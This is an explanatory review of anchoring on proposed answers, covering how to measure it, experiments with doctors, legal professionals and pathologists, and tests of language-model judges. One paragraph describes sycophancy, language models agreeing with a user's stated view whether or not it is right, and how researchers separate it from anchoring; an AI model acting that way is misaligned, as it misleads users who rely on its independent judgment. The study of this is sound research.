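# Anchoring of human and language-model reviewers on a proposed answer

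## What does it mean to be anchored on a proposed answer?

Anchoring occurs when a judgment shifts towards a value the judge saw beforehand, called the anchor, by more than the information in that value justifies. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, mainly by asking people to guess quantities. It matters for review because reviewers often start from an existing answer. For example, a second doctor may read the first doctor's diagnosis before examining the patient. A model judge, which is a language model that grades, compares or checks answers, may receive an earlier grade before producing its own.

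Suppose two pathologists are asked to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same image of stained tissue. One sees only the image and writes down 40. The other also sees a computer program's estimate of 60, and writes down 54. The program's 60 is a proposed answer, meaning a conclusion, score, diagnosis or plan that another person or a machine has put forward for review. The first pathologist has done a blind review, assessing the case without seeing the proposed answer, while the second has done an informed review, with the proposed answer in view from the start. In a two-step review, a pathologist records 40, then sees the 60 and may revise.

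The case doesn't show that the program raised the second pathologist's estimate by 14 points. Two pathologists can disagree about an image without a program, and the second might have written 54 anyway. Even if the 60 did change the estimate, the change may have been sensible.

### How far a reviewer should move

A competent proposer's answer is evidence about the case. A pathologist who learns that a good colleague arrived at 60 has learned something about the tissue, and would lose information by ignoring it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) compares this to pricing a four-bedroom house, where a buyer does well to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust.

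There is an exact answer to how far the reviewer should move, under simplifying assumptions. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, take two people who estimate the same unknown quantity. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, the errors are independent of each other, and neither person errs systematically high or low. Error variance, the average squared error, measures how inaccurate each of them is. The most likely true value is then a weighted mean of the two estimates, with

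best weight on the proposal = reviewer's error variance / (reviewer's error variance + proposer's error variance)

If the reviewer's error variance is three times the proposer's, the proposal deserves a weight of 0.75.

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40 and then sees the proposed 60. If the two estimates are equally accurate, the best weight on the proposal is 0.5, which gives a final estimate of 50. If the proposer's error variance is four times the pathologist's, the best weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, which gives 44. A pathologist who ends at 54 has moved 14 of the 20 points toward the proposal, a weight of 0.7. That weight is 0.2 too high in the first case and 0.5 too high in the second. If the proposer is accurate enough, though, 54 is the best final estimate or even too low.

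| Proposer's error variance (reviewer's = 1) | Best weight on the proposal | Best final estimate | Excess weight in a final estimate of 54 | Error variance of a reviewer who always uses weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 58 | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| 3/7 | 0.7 | 54 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 44 | 0.5 | 2.05 |

The last column shows that a reviewer can put too much weight on a proposal and still be much more accurate than they would be alone. A reviewer who leans too heavily on an equally good proposer has an error variance of 0.58, compared with the ideal of 0.50 and the 1 they would have if they ignored the proposal. But leaning just as heavily on the poor proposer in the bottom row roughly doubles the error variance that the reviewer had alone.

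Real reviewers seldom satisfy the assumptions. A proposer and a reviewer who trained on the same material will share some mistakes, which makes the proposal less informative. In the bottom row, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors lowers the best weight from 0.2 to zero. The reviewer also has to know how accurate the proposer is. Bednarik and Schultze model a reviewer who misjudges the ratio of the two variances, and find that using a badly misjudged weight can be less accurate than taking a plain average. A pathologist in the bottom row who believed the proposer's error variance was 3/7 of their own would arrive at 54 with correct arithmetic. The final number alone would not show whether the pathologist had misjudged the proposer's skill or been pulled involuntarily toward the proposal.

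By this benchmark, people in laboratory experiments usually move too little. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational figure for well-meant, independent advice, which makes sense if the adviser is about as good as oneself. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* notes in its review of earlier work that people discriminate between advisers to a degree, but still often underweight valuable advice.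 Evidence of anchoring therefore requires a measurement of how far reviewers moved towards a proposal and some idea of how far they should have moved, not just the finding that they moved.

### Measuring the shift

The oldest of the usual measures compares groups. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor. They took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as a low and a high anchor. Other participants then judged whether the true value lay above or below one of the anchors, and gave an estimate of their own. The anchoring index is

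(median estimate of the high-anchor group − median estimate of the low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. If pathologists who see a proposed 20 give a median of 34, and those who see a proposed 60 give a median of 46, the index is 12/40, or 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. In the best-known anchoring experiment, a rigged wheel stopped at 10 or 65, and the median guesses that followed were 25 and 45 per cent, which gives an index of 20/55, or about 0.36.

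A high anchoring index can reflect good reasoning. *Fooling with facts* (2019) found a mean index of 0.61 in a large online experiment, compared with 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman, and attributes the size of its index to the kind of anchor it used. Most of the anchors gave a past value of the quantity being estimated, in the same unit, which is a reasonable basis for an estimate.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on anchoring questions. On general-knowledge questions the median anchoring index was exactly 0, because the model gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented quantities the index was 0.90 to 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the anchor. It could not have learned these quantities in training, and the anchor was the only number it was given. The same model can therefore seem unaffected by anchors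 or almost entirely dependent on them, depending on the question, and neither figure shows whether its use of the anchor was reasonable.

Variants of the formula can mislead in other ways. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) queried each model 100 times per anchor and counted a question as showing an obvious effect if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. It used the absolute value of the index because some models' answers to a few questions moved away from the anchor. Movement in either direction therefore raises the score.

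The second measure follows individual reviewers. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the reviewer's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Researchers measure weight of advice with the judge-advisor system, an experimental form of two-step review in which a participant estimates a quantity, sees another estimate and answers again. Keeping the first estimate scores 0 and adopting the advice scores 1, so a pathologist who moves from 40 to 54 after seeing an estimate of 60 scores 14/20, or 0.7. The score is negative when someone moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when someone overshoots it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the difference between them is the denominator. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) add in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the common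 practice of clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 may mask the true size of the effect.

An average weight can also mislead about how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. They cite earlier work by Soll and Larrick that found peaks in the distribution of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1. The difference matters in a review process because reviewers who move every estimate slightly towards the proposal will pass on a smaller version of its errors, while those who occasionally adopt it fully will pass on some errors unchanged.

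Reviewers in an informed review make no first estimate, so the weight can't be computed. A pathologist who ends at 54 after seeing a proposed 60 might have said 40 unaided (a weight of 0.7), or 48 (0.5), or 53 (about 0.14). Asking the pathologist afterwards for an unaided estimate only produces another judgment made after seeing the 60. An experimenter can instead compare groups, using the median of reviewers who worked blind in place of the missing first estimate. If the blind median is 40 and the informed median is 54, the group as a whole moved 0.7 of the way to 60.

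*Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* uses this control-group form of the anchoring index but replaces the control group's median with an official prevalence figure, because respondents in the pilot survey found it hard to estimate the prevalence of disease without a hint. Such a substitution can easily distort the index. If people would have guessed too high even without an anchor, part of that error counts as the effect of a high anchor.

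Recording a first estimate can also anchor a reviewer. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes anchoring as insufficient adjustment from an initial value, and notes that this value can be the person's own partial computation. A reviewer who writes down 40 could therefore stay too close to that number, just as a proposed answer of 60 can pull a reviewer's estimate towards it.

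Many reviews end in a diagnosis or a verdict, so a reviewer can't move partway toward the proposed answer. For these reviews, experimenters usually measure how often reviewers agree with proposals known to be wrong. Some reviewers would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. If 30% of reviewers who are shown a wrong diagnosis endorse it, and 20% of blind reviewers reach it on their own, seeing it accounts for 10 percentage points. The part that matters is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong proposal that the reviewer would have rejected unaided. Rosbach and colleagues came close to counting it directly. Their 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages alone and, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate beside the image. About 7% of the time, a wrong suggestion overturned a correct assessment.

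Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by such counts. If a proposer is right 85 times in 100, and a reviewer working alone is right 65 times and can't tell good proposals from bad, the reviewer's best policy is to accept everything, including all 15 wrong proposals. The measure is then at its maximum even though the reviewer has followed the best available policy. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They call this over-reliance only when the probability is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. They also separate two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong cases.

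This is a better standard for deciding whether to blame the reviewer. The plain count is still useful to people affected by the errors, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of irrationality. Both require knowing what the reviewer would have answered without seeing the proposed answer.

### What an experiment has to randomise

Ordinary records of reviews cannot show anchoring, because reviewers and proposers also agree when they have simply looked at the same case. A program and a pathologist will both give a high number for an image full of tumour cells. Comparing informed with blind reviews in a working hospital has a further problem if, for example, doctors use the program mostly for difficult images. Randomly assigning which reviewers see the proposal solves both problems. The two groups then differ on average only in whether they saw the proposal, so a difference in their answers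 is an effect of seeing it.

That still does not show whether the effect was larger than it should have been. An experimenter can also randomise the proposal, using a coin toss to decide whether a pathologist sees 30 or 60 beside the same image. The correct answer is the same for both groups, and any gap between their estimates comes from the proposals.

But the reviewers do not know about the coin. Collins makes this point about two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. During training, the experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure. In the test phase of the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's predictions, which left it 58% accurate over 36 trials. Workers often followed the reversed predictions, and Rastogi and colleagues called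 this anchoring bias. Collins thinks this looks like reasonable trust in what the experimenters had said. He adds that in the second experiment, the conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

The objection seems correct within its limits. Planted errors show that a proposal shifts people's answers and that a bad proposal makes those answers worse. To show that the answers shifted more than was justified, an experimenter must either work out the justified shift, as in the 40 and 60 example, or use a number the reviewer knows is uninformative.

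In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the pathologist's final answer as the pathologist's own earlier estimate. They take this as confirming anchoring bias. Yet two equally good estimators should give each other's estimates about equal weight. Their paper also cites 50% as the generally rational weight for independent advice, and their pathologists became more accurate with the AI's help.

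Holding the number constant and varying only its supposed source avoids much of the difficulty. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used this design to test language models on 50 factual questions. The high anchor was the true value multiplied by 1.5, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Each model answered every question with no anchor, with each anchor presented as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and with each anchor presented as coming from a reliable reference source. This gives two anchoring indices, one for each supposed source, computed on logarithms because the anchors lie at equal ratios from the truth. The index for the random numbers should be zero, and any excess is anchoring in the strict sense. The difference between the two indices measures how much more a model moves toward an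 anchor when it has a reason to. Jhang acknowledges that a model that knows the exact answer can reasonably ignore both anchors, so its indices are little guide to how it treats a source when it is unsure.

### Other causes of the same shift

Even a shift that is plainly too large may come from deference to authority rather than from having seen a number. A junior pathologist may believe the answer is 40 but sign off 54 because the head of department proposed 60. When the proposal comes from a machine, deference overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to treat automated suggestions as infallible. Changing the stated source can help to distinguish deference from anchoring. If the same 60 is attributed to a source of no standing, deference should vanish but the anchor should still have an effect. Collins notes that when the only measure is whether people agree with an AI, as in the first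 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people who adjust from an anchor look the same as people who defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to.

Saving effort is harder to separate from anchoring because it is also one of the proposed explanations for it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* cites a 1971 interpretation that people keep their starting estimate and integrate new evidence crudely to reduce mental strain. A reviewer who agrees just to save time goes further and skips the assessment. Time limits affect both behaviors. The workers in that first experiment contradicted wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had less, and Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased the weight of the program's estimate. Neither result shows whether people had adjusted too little or had stopped looking.

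Language models also show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is right. If a user writes "I think the answer is 60" and the model answers 54, it may be responding to the number as an anchor or to the user's opinion. To separate the two, researchers can present 60 as the user's belief, as the estimate of an equally qualified third party, and as a random number. An answer that shifts toward 60 only when it is the user's belief suggests sycophancy, while one that also shifts when 60 is a random number suggests anchoring.

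## How strong is anchoring in people, and what causes it?

People's estimates can shift towards a number that has nothing to do with the question. In the classic case, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a rigged wheel spin before estimating the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their median guess was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65.

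Later experiments tested professionals in a similar way. Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents to value a house after looking round it and reading an information packet. The listing price in the packet varied, and the agents' valuations followed it. This shows that experts respond to a suggested figure even in their own field, but a listing price is normally some evidence of a house's value, so it may have been sensible for the agents to give it some weight.

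Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) removed that ambiguity by having legal professionals throw dice before they sentenced a defendant in a made-up case. Higher throws led to longer sentences. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, list three experiments from that work, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary within a group). The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the experiment with 52 participants runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 standard deviations.

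### Anchored estimates and medical decisions

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, tested whether an anchored estimate leads to a different decision. They mailed a case description to family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath. Some of her results suggested a pulmonary embolism, a potentially lethal blockage in the arteries of the lung, and others counted against it. Half the doctors were first asked whether the chance of an embolism was above or below 1%, and the rest whether it was above or below 90%. Each doctor then estimated the chance. The average estimate was 23% in the 1% group and 53% in the 90% group.

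The two groups nevertheless chose much the same treatment. Brewer and colleagues scored each doctor's most aggressive step from 1 (wait and see) to 3 (medicate or admit to hospital), and found a correlation of −0.01 between the anchor and this score. This may be because 112 of the 174 doctors in this analysis chose further tests, which are defensible whether the chance of an embolism is 23% or 53%.

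The study also only narrowly rules out the effect on treatment that its other correlations predict. The anchor correlated 0.51 with the doctors' estimates, and the estimates correlated 0.33 with treatment. If the anchor affected treatment only through the estimates, its correlation with treatment should have been about 0.17 (0.51 × 0.33). The observed correlation was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction for the 174 doctors. In a companion experiment, HIV-positive patients judged how likely a partner was to have become infected after a condom broke. Their average estimates were 43% after a low anchor and 64% after a high one, but again, their recommendations to the partner did not differ reliably.

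### Replications and pooled results

Anchoring held up well in a large replication study. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and anchoring was one of the ten that replicated consistently. The study used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and gave participants a number that was too high or too low before asking for an estimate. Because the experimenters chose those numbers, the study confirms that people move towards a number someone gives them, but it doesn't test how they respond to a number they know is random.

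*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, is the largest pooled analysis, covering 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. Results varied widely, and Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of that variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance.

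One of those differences is whether the anchor is random. Schley and Weingarten report a smaller effect or none for random numbers, for numbers on a different dimension from the answer (such as a length shown before a question about weight), and for incidental numbers, which people merely happen to see. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that the effect of incidental numbers does not hold up, and adds that Shanks and colleagues (2020) concluded the same from a meta-analysis and new experiments. A patient's room number should therefore have little or no effect on a doctor's estimate of the patient's risk, even though a colleague's estimate does.

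Anchoring on prices has also been hard to reproduce. Ariely and colleagues had people write down the last two digits of their social security number, consider whether they would pay that many dollars for goods such as wine and chocolate, and then bid. People with high digits bid 60 to 120% more than people with low ones. But Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) drew numbers with a spreadsheet's random function, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) rolled a die, and neither group reproduced the effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and noted that later work on what people will pay or accept found weaker and less consistent effects than the early experiments. The average of 0.825 therefore probably overstates anchoring in the strict sense, since it includes many studies in which people could have taken the number as a hint.

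The legal studies give more detail on relevance and expertise. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 experiments in which 8,549 participants set damages or prison terms. They counted an anchor as potentially relevant if one of the parties had proposed it, and as irrelevant if it came from, for example, a heckler or a television court show. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Legal experiments | Anchor compared with no anchor | High anchor compared with low anchor |
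|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, corrected for missing unpublished results | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Lay participants | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Potentially relevant anchors | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchors | 0.59 | 0.65 (two results only) |

Correcting for unpublished results lowers the estimates by about a third. Professionals' answers moved less than lay people's, and irrelevant anchors had less effect than potentially relevant ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gap between professionals and lay people is also small compared with the anchoring effect itself.

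Knowledge of the question may protect people from anchoring more than professional status does. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found smaller effects among people who felt they knew more about the subject. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's analysis, also reported smaller effects with greater knowledge. This would help explain why the Iowa doctors' estimates moved so far. Brewer and colleagues chose pulmonary embolism partly because it is notoriously hard to diagnose, so the doctors' training gave them no firm answer to compare with the 1% or 90% anchor. Reviewers are likely to be most open to an anchor on difficult cases, where they also most need a second view.

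### Insufficient adjustment

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. The main explanations have different implications for a proposed answer that comes with reasons, such as a tumour-cell estimate of 60% with a note about densely packed cells at the edge of the image. The experiments described here mostly used numbers without reasons, so the implications that follow are inferences from each theory.

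Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. They gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320. People apparently multiplied the first few numbers, then adjusted upwards by far too little.

Epley and Gilovich later described the adjustment as a loop. A person checks whether the starting value is plausible, changes it a little if it isn't, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Suppose a pathologist would accept anything from 30% to 50% for an image. That pathologist would adjust a proposed 60% down to 50% and a proposed 20% up to 30%. Someone who knows more has a narrower range of plausible values, perhaps 38% to 42%, so the same two proposals lead to nearly the same answer. This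 fits the finding that knowledge reduces anchoring.

Some people report adjusting in steps. Frech and colleagues (2020) had participants in a price negotiation record every adjustment, and the steps moved in one direction and became smaller. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) derived a stricter test in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If adjustment takes time, people who have to answer quickly should complete fewer steps and end nearer to the anchor. For example, a pathologist who adjusts down from an anchor of 60 in steps of 5 would answer 55 instead of 50 if time ran out after one step.

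Four preregistered studies, with 898 participants in total, tested whether time pressure affects anchoring. In the cleanest of these, 368 people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood after seeing a number described as another participant's answer. People under time pressure took 4.2 seconds on average, against 9.9 seconds for the others. Both groups' answers moved strongly towards the number, and time pressure made no significant difference. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. One weakness is that people in the first study reported feeling no more hurried with a time limit than without one.

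Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the theory is wrong, and suggest that people may adjust back and forth. The evidence on mental effort is also mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found stronger anchoring when people had to do a second task at the same time, and interprets its results as more consistent with adjustment than with selective accessibility. But Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated earlier experiments by Epley and Gilovich and found that a second task had no effect on anchoring. People may well adjust in some way, but the simple account, in which they move away from the anchor until they run out of time, has failed its most direct test.

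If people do stop at the first plausible value, reasons given for a proposed answer should strengthen anchoring by making values near that answer seem plausible. The note about densely packed cells might persuade the pathologist that 55% is possible, and she would then adjust from 60% and stop at 55%. A reviewer would accept a wrong answer unchanged if it already looked plausible.

### Selective accessibility

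Strack and Mussweiler explained anchoring through memory. On their account, a person who considers whether the anchor could be right looks for facts that would support it. The person usually rejects the anchor, but those facts are still easy to recall and influence the person's estimate. For example, a pathologist who considers whether 60% of the cells could be tumour cells looks for crowded areas of the image. The pathologist may decide that 60% is too high but still have those areas in mind when choosing a figure.

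Response times gave this theory some support. Strack and Mussweiler found that people made their own estimate faster after considering a plausible anchor than after an implausible one. That makes sense if considering a plausible anchor brings useful facts to mind, while people can reject an implausible one without thinking about the subject.

Later tests went against selective accessibility, and Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified, citing Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021). The legal experiments don't clearly support it either. The theory implies that anchoring should be stronger when people have to say whether the answer is above or below the anchor, because the question makes them consider the anchor. When Bystranowski and colleagues compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.59 standard deviations with such a question and 0.58 without it. When they compared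 high with low anchors, the effect was 1.06 with the question and 0.78 without it, but that difference was not statistically significant. The dispute continues because Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argue from people's eye movements that both processes occur.

If the memory account is right, a proposal with reasons should be especially hard to resist, because the proposer has already done the one-sided search for supporting facts. Even a reviewer who rejects the conclusion will remember those facts. The remedy would be to supply or look for facts against the proposal.

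### A distorted response scale

Frederick and Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor can change how people translate their beliefs about a case into numbers without changing the beliefs themselves. Someone who has just considered 90% becomes more sensitive to differences near the top of the scale. A 50% risk then seems further below 90% than it otherwise would, and so feels low. The person therefore has to give a higher number to express the same sense of danger.

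Brewer and colleagues favoured scale distortion as the explanation for their doctors' responses, although they think selective recall may also play a part. Scale distortion can explain how doctors gave much higher estimates after the 90% anchor without treating the patient more aggressively. It also fits the finding that, among doctors who gave the same estimate, those who had seen 90% chose slightly milder treatment than those who had seen 1%, as they would if an estimate of, say, 50% felt lower to them.

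The journal's editor offered a simpler reading of that result. Doctors who worry more may treat more aggressively and give higher estimates to justify doing so. If so, a doctor who says 50% after a low anchor probably worries more than one who says 50% after a high anchor, and would treat more aggressively for that reason alone. Brewer and colleagues accept that their data can't exclude this.

Other experiments tentatively support the idea that anchors mainly distort the numbers people give. Chapman and Bornstein (1996) found that a larger claim for compensation led people to award more money without making them think the injury was worse. But the comparisons that Bystranowski and colleagues took from that study had only 11 to 14 participants each, too few to rule out a change in how people saw the injury. Röseler and colleagues found no overall anchoring effect in the study where people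 chose between two options, and mixed results in the one where they marked a position on a visual scale. These results fit this idea, but the study with two options had only 60 participants.

On this account, the proposer's reasons don't affect the distortion. The proposed number would change the number the reviewer gives, but not how the reviewer sees the case. A diagnosis proposed in words has no numerical scale to distort, so if it sways the reviewer, the cause must be something else.

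### Inference about why the number was mentioned

People normally assume that someone who mentions a number in a question has a reason for choosing it. Schwarz and colleagues (1985) showed this by asking people how much television they watched each day. One group chose from answers that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while the other group's answers began at "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. People seem to have taken the middle of the list as normal and answered accordingly. This effect was among the ten that Klein and colleagues replicated.

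The same inference could explain many anchoring results. Brewer and colleagues chose the doctor's anchor at random but didn't tell the doctors so. A doctor asked whether the chance is more or less than 90% may reasonably suspect that the case is dangerous. When asked by Chapman and Johnson (1999), quite a few participants said that even arbitrary digits were informative about an item's value.

This explanation fits the pooled results well. It predicts that anchoring should shrink when a number is obviously random or measures something else, and Schley and Weingarten report both patterns. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found weaker effects when the anchor was less diagnostic, meaning less informative about the answer, and identifies this as one of the two most important influences on effect size.

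But it can't explain everything. Legal professionals who threw dice knew where the number came from. In another experiment, Strack and Mussweiler asked some people whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. Nobody could take either age for a serious suggestion, yet the first group's average estimate of his age at death was 50 and the second group's was 67.

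Under this account, a proposed number should pull reviewers more strongly when it comes with good reasons, because these show that the proposer examined the case. Poor reasons should weaken the pull, because they show that the number deserves little weight. Much of the resulting movement toward the number would be proper use of evidence. Reviewers would make mistakes when they assume that a number the proposer guessed came from careful work.

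### Warnings, incentives and "consider the opposite"

Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. Wilson and colleagues (1996), whose experiments Brewer and colleagues describe, warned participants that the anchor would bias their answers and told some of them in which direction. They also offered $50 to the most accurate participant. Neither the warnings nor the prize removed the effect. In one task, people estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed, and every group that had seen the anchor gave higher estimates than a group that had not, whatever warning they had received. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues also found that a warning did not change the strength of anchoring. This is probably because people don't notice the influence and so don't know how much to correct for it.

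Paying people for accuracy has at most a small effect on anchoring. Schley and Weingarten found weaker anchoring in studies that paid for accuracy, but those studies may differ from the others in many ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* gives better evidence on payment itself because it tested incentives experimentally, and it found a small or null effect.

Making people answerable for their judgments did not reduce anchoring either. Brewer and colleagues told some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, asked when the reviewers could contact them, and required a written justification. These doctors gave average estimates of 21% after the low anchor and 54% after the high one, compared with 24% and 53% for the rest. They had evidently noticed the manipulation, because it changed their answers to another question in the survey. This result gives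 no reason to expect that requiring reviewers to justify their conclusions would reduce anchoring, though such a rule may have other benefits.

Waiting is unlikely to reduce anchoring either. In three experiments, Mussweiler had half of the participants give their estimate a week after they considered the anchor. Their estimates were anchored about as much as those of participants who answered at once.

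"Consider the opposite", in which people think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong before they answer, has the best record of reducing anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeifer (2000) found in two studies, one of them with experts, that listing arguments against a suggested value reduced its influence. They designed the method to counteract selective accessibility, but its success doesn't prove that selective accessibility causes anchoring, because arguments against a value could also make people adjust further from it or recognise that it is a weak proposal. Both Schley and Weingarten's analysis and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found smaller effects where researchers had tried to reduce anchoring.

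The drawback of this method is that a reviewer who has to argue against every proposal will also argue against the correct ones, and may move away from them. An organisation could try to limit this by using the method only for reviewers who are easily swayed, but it would have trouble identifying them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, and found that existing tests do not reliably measure a person's susceptibility. Changing what all reviewers see, and when, avoids the need to identify the susceptible ones.

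## Does a first expert's opinion sway the second?

In most anchoring experiments, the anchor is a number chosen by the experimenter. A doctor giving a second opinion starts from the diagnosis of a colleague who has examined the same patient or tissue and is often right. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that measured how far such a diagnosis sways the second doctor. The participants were 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples.

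### The dermatopathology trial

Each participant diagnosed 18 biopsies of melanocytic lesions, which range from ordinary moles to melanomas. The study used 90 cases, divided into five sets. Participants put each biopsy in one of five classes, from class I for benign growths to class V for the more advanced invasive melanomas. In this round, no participant saw another doctor's diagnosis.

At least a year later, the participants received the same 18 biopsies again. UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* reports that the researchers did not tell them the cases were repeats. This time, a random subset of the cases came with a diagnosis from another experienced dermatopathologist. These diagnoses were genuine, but the researchers chose at random whether each would be more or less severe than the participant's own first-round diagnosis. For the remaining cases, the researchers said no earlier diagnosis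 was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 diagnoses.

The cases with no earlier diagnosis are needed for comparison because pathologists may change their minds about a hard biopsy unprompted. Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own as participants who saw none (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs (1.19 to 1.59). If participants raised 20 of 100 diagnoses unprompted, for example, they would raise about 30 after seeing more severe ones.

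Some participants abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The researchers judged correctness against the consensus of three experts in these lesions. The Hospitalist (2022) gives the relative risks separately for cases that the participant had diagnosed correctly and incorrectly when blind:

| Participant's blind diagnosis | Relative risk of raising it after seeing a more severe one | Relative risk of lowering it after seeing a less severe one |
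|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.96 (1.31 to 2.93) | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.64) |
| Incorrect | 1.46 (1.27 to 1.68) | 1.32 (1.07 to 1.64) |
| All cases | 1.52 (1.34 to 1.73) | 1.38 (1.19 to 1.59) |

The ratio of 1.96 doesn't necessarily mean that participants were easier to sway when they had been right. Its interval overlaps with the one below it, and a ratio depends on the starting rate. People who got a case right the first time probably change their answer less often on a second look. An extra 10 changes per 100 cases would double a starting rate of 10 but increase a rate of 20 by only half.

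Participants were poor judges of their own susceptibility. In a survey before the trial, 31% said a first opinion did not influence them at all, and the other 69% said it influenced them somewhat. The relative risk of raising a diagnosis after seeing a more severe one was 1.29 in the first group and 1.64 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The relative risk of lowering a diagnosis was nearly identical in the two groups. Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) adds that 85% of participants preferred to have the earlier diagnosis before giving a second opinion.

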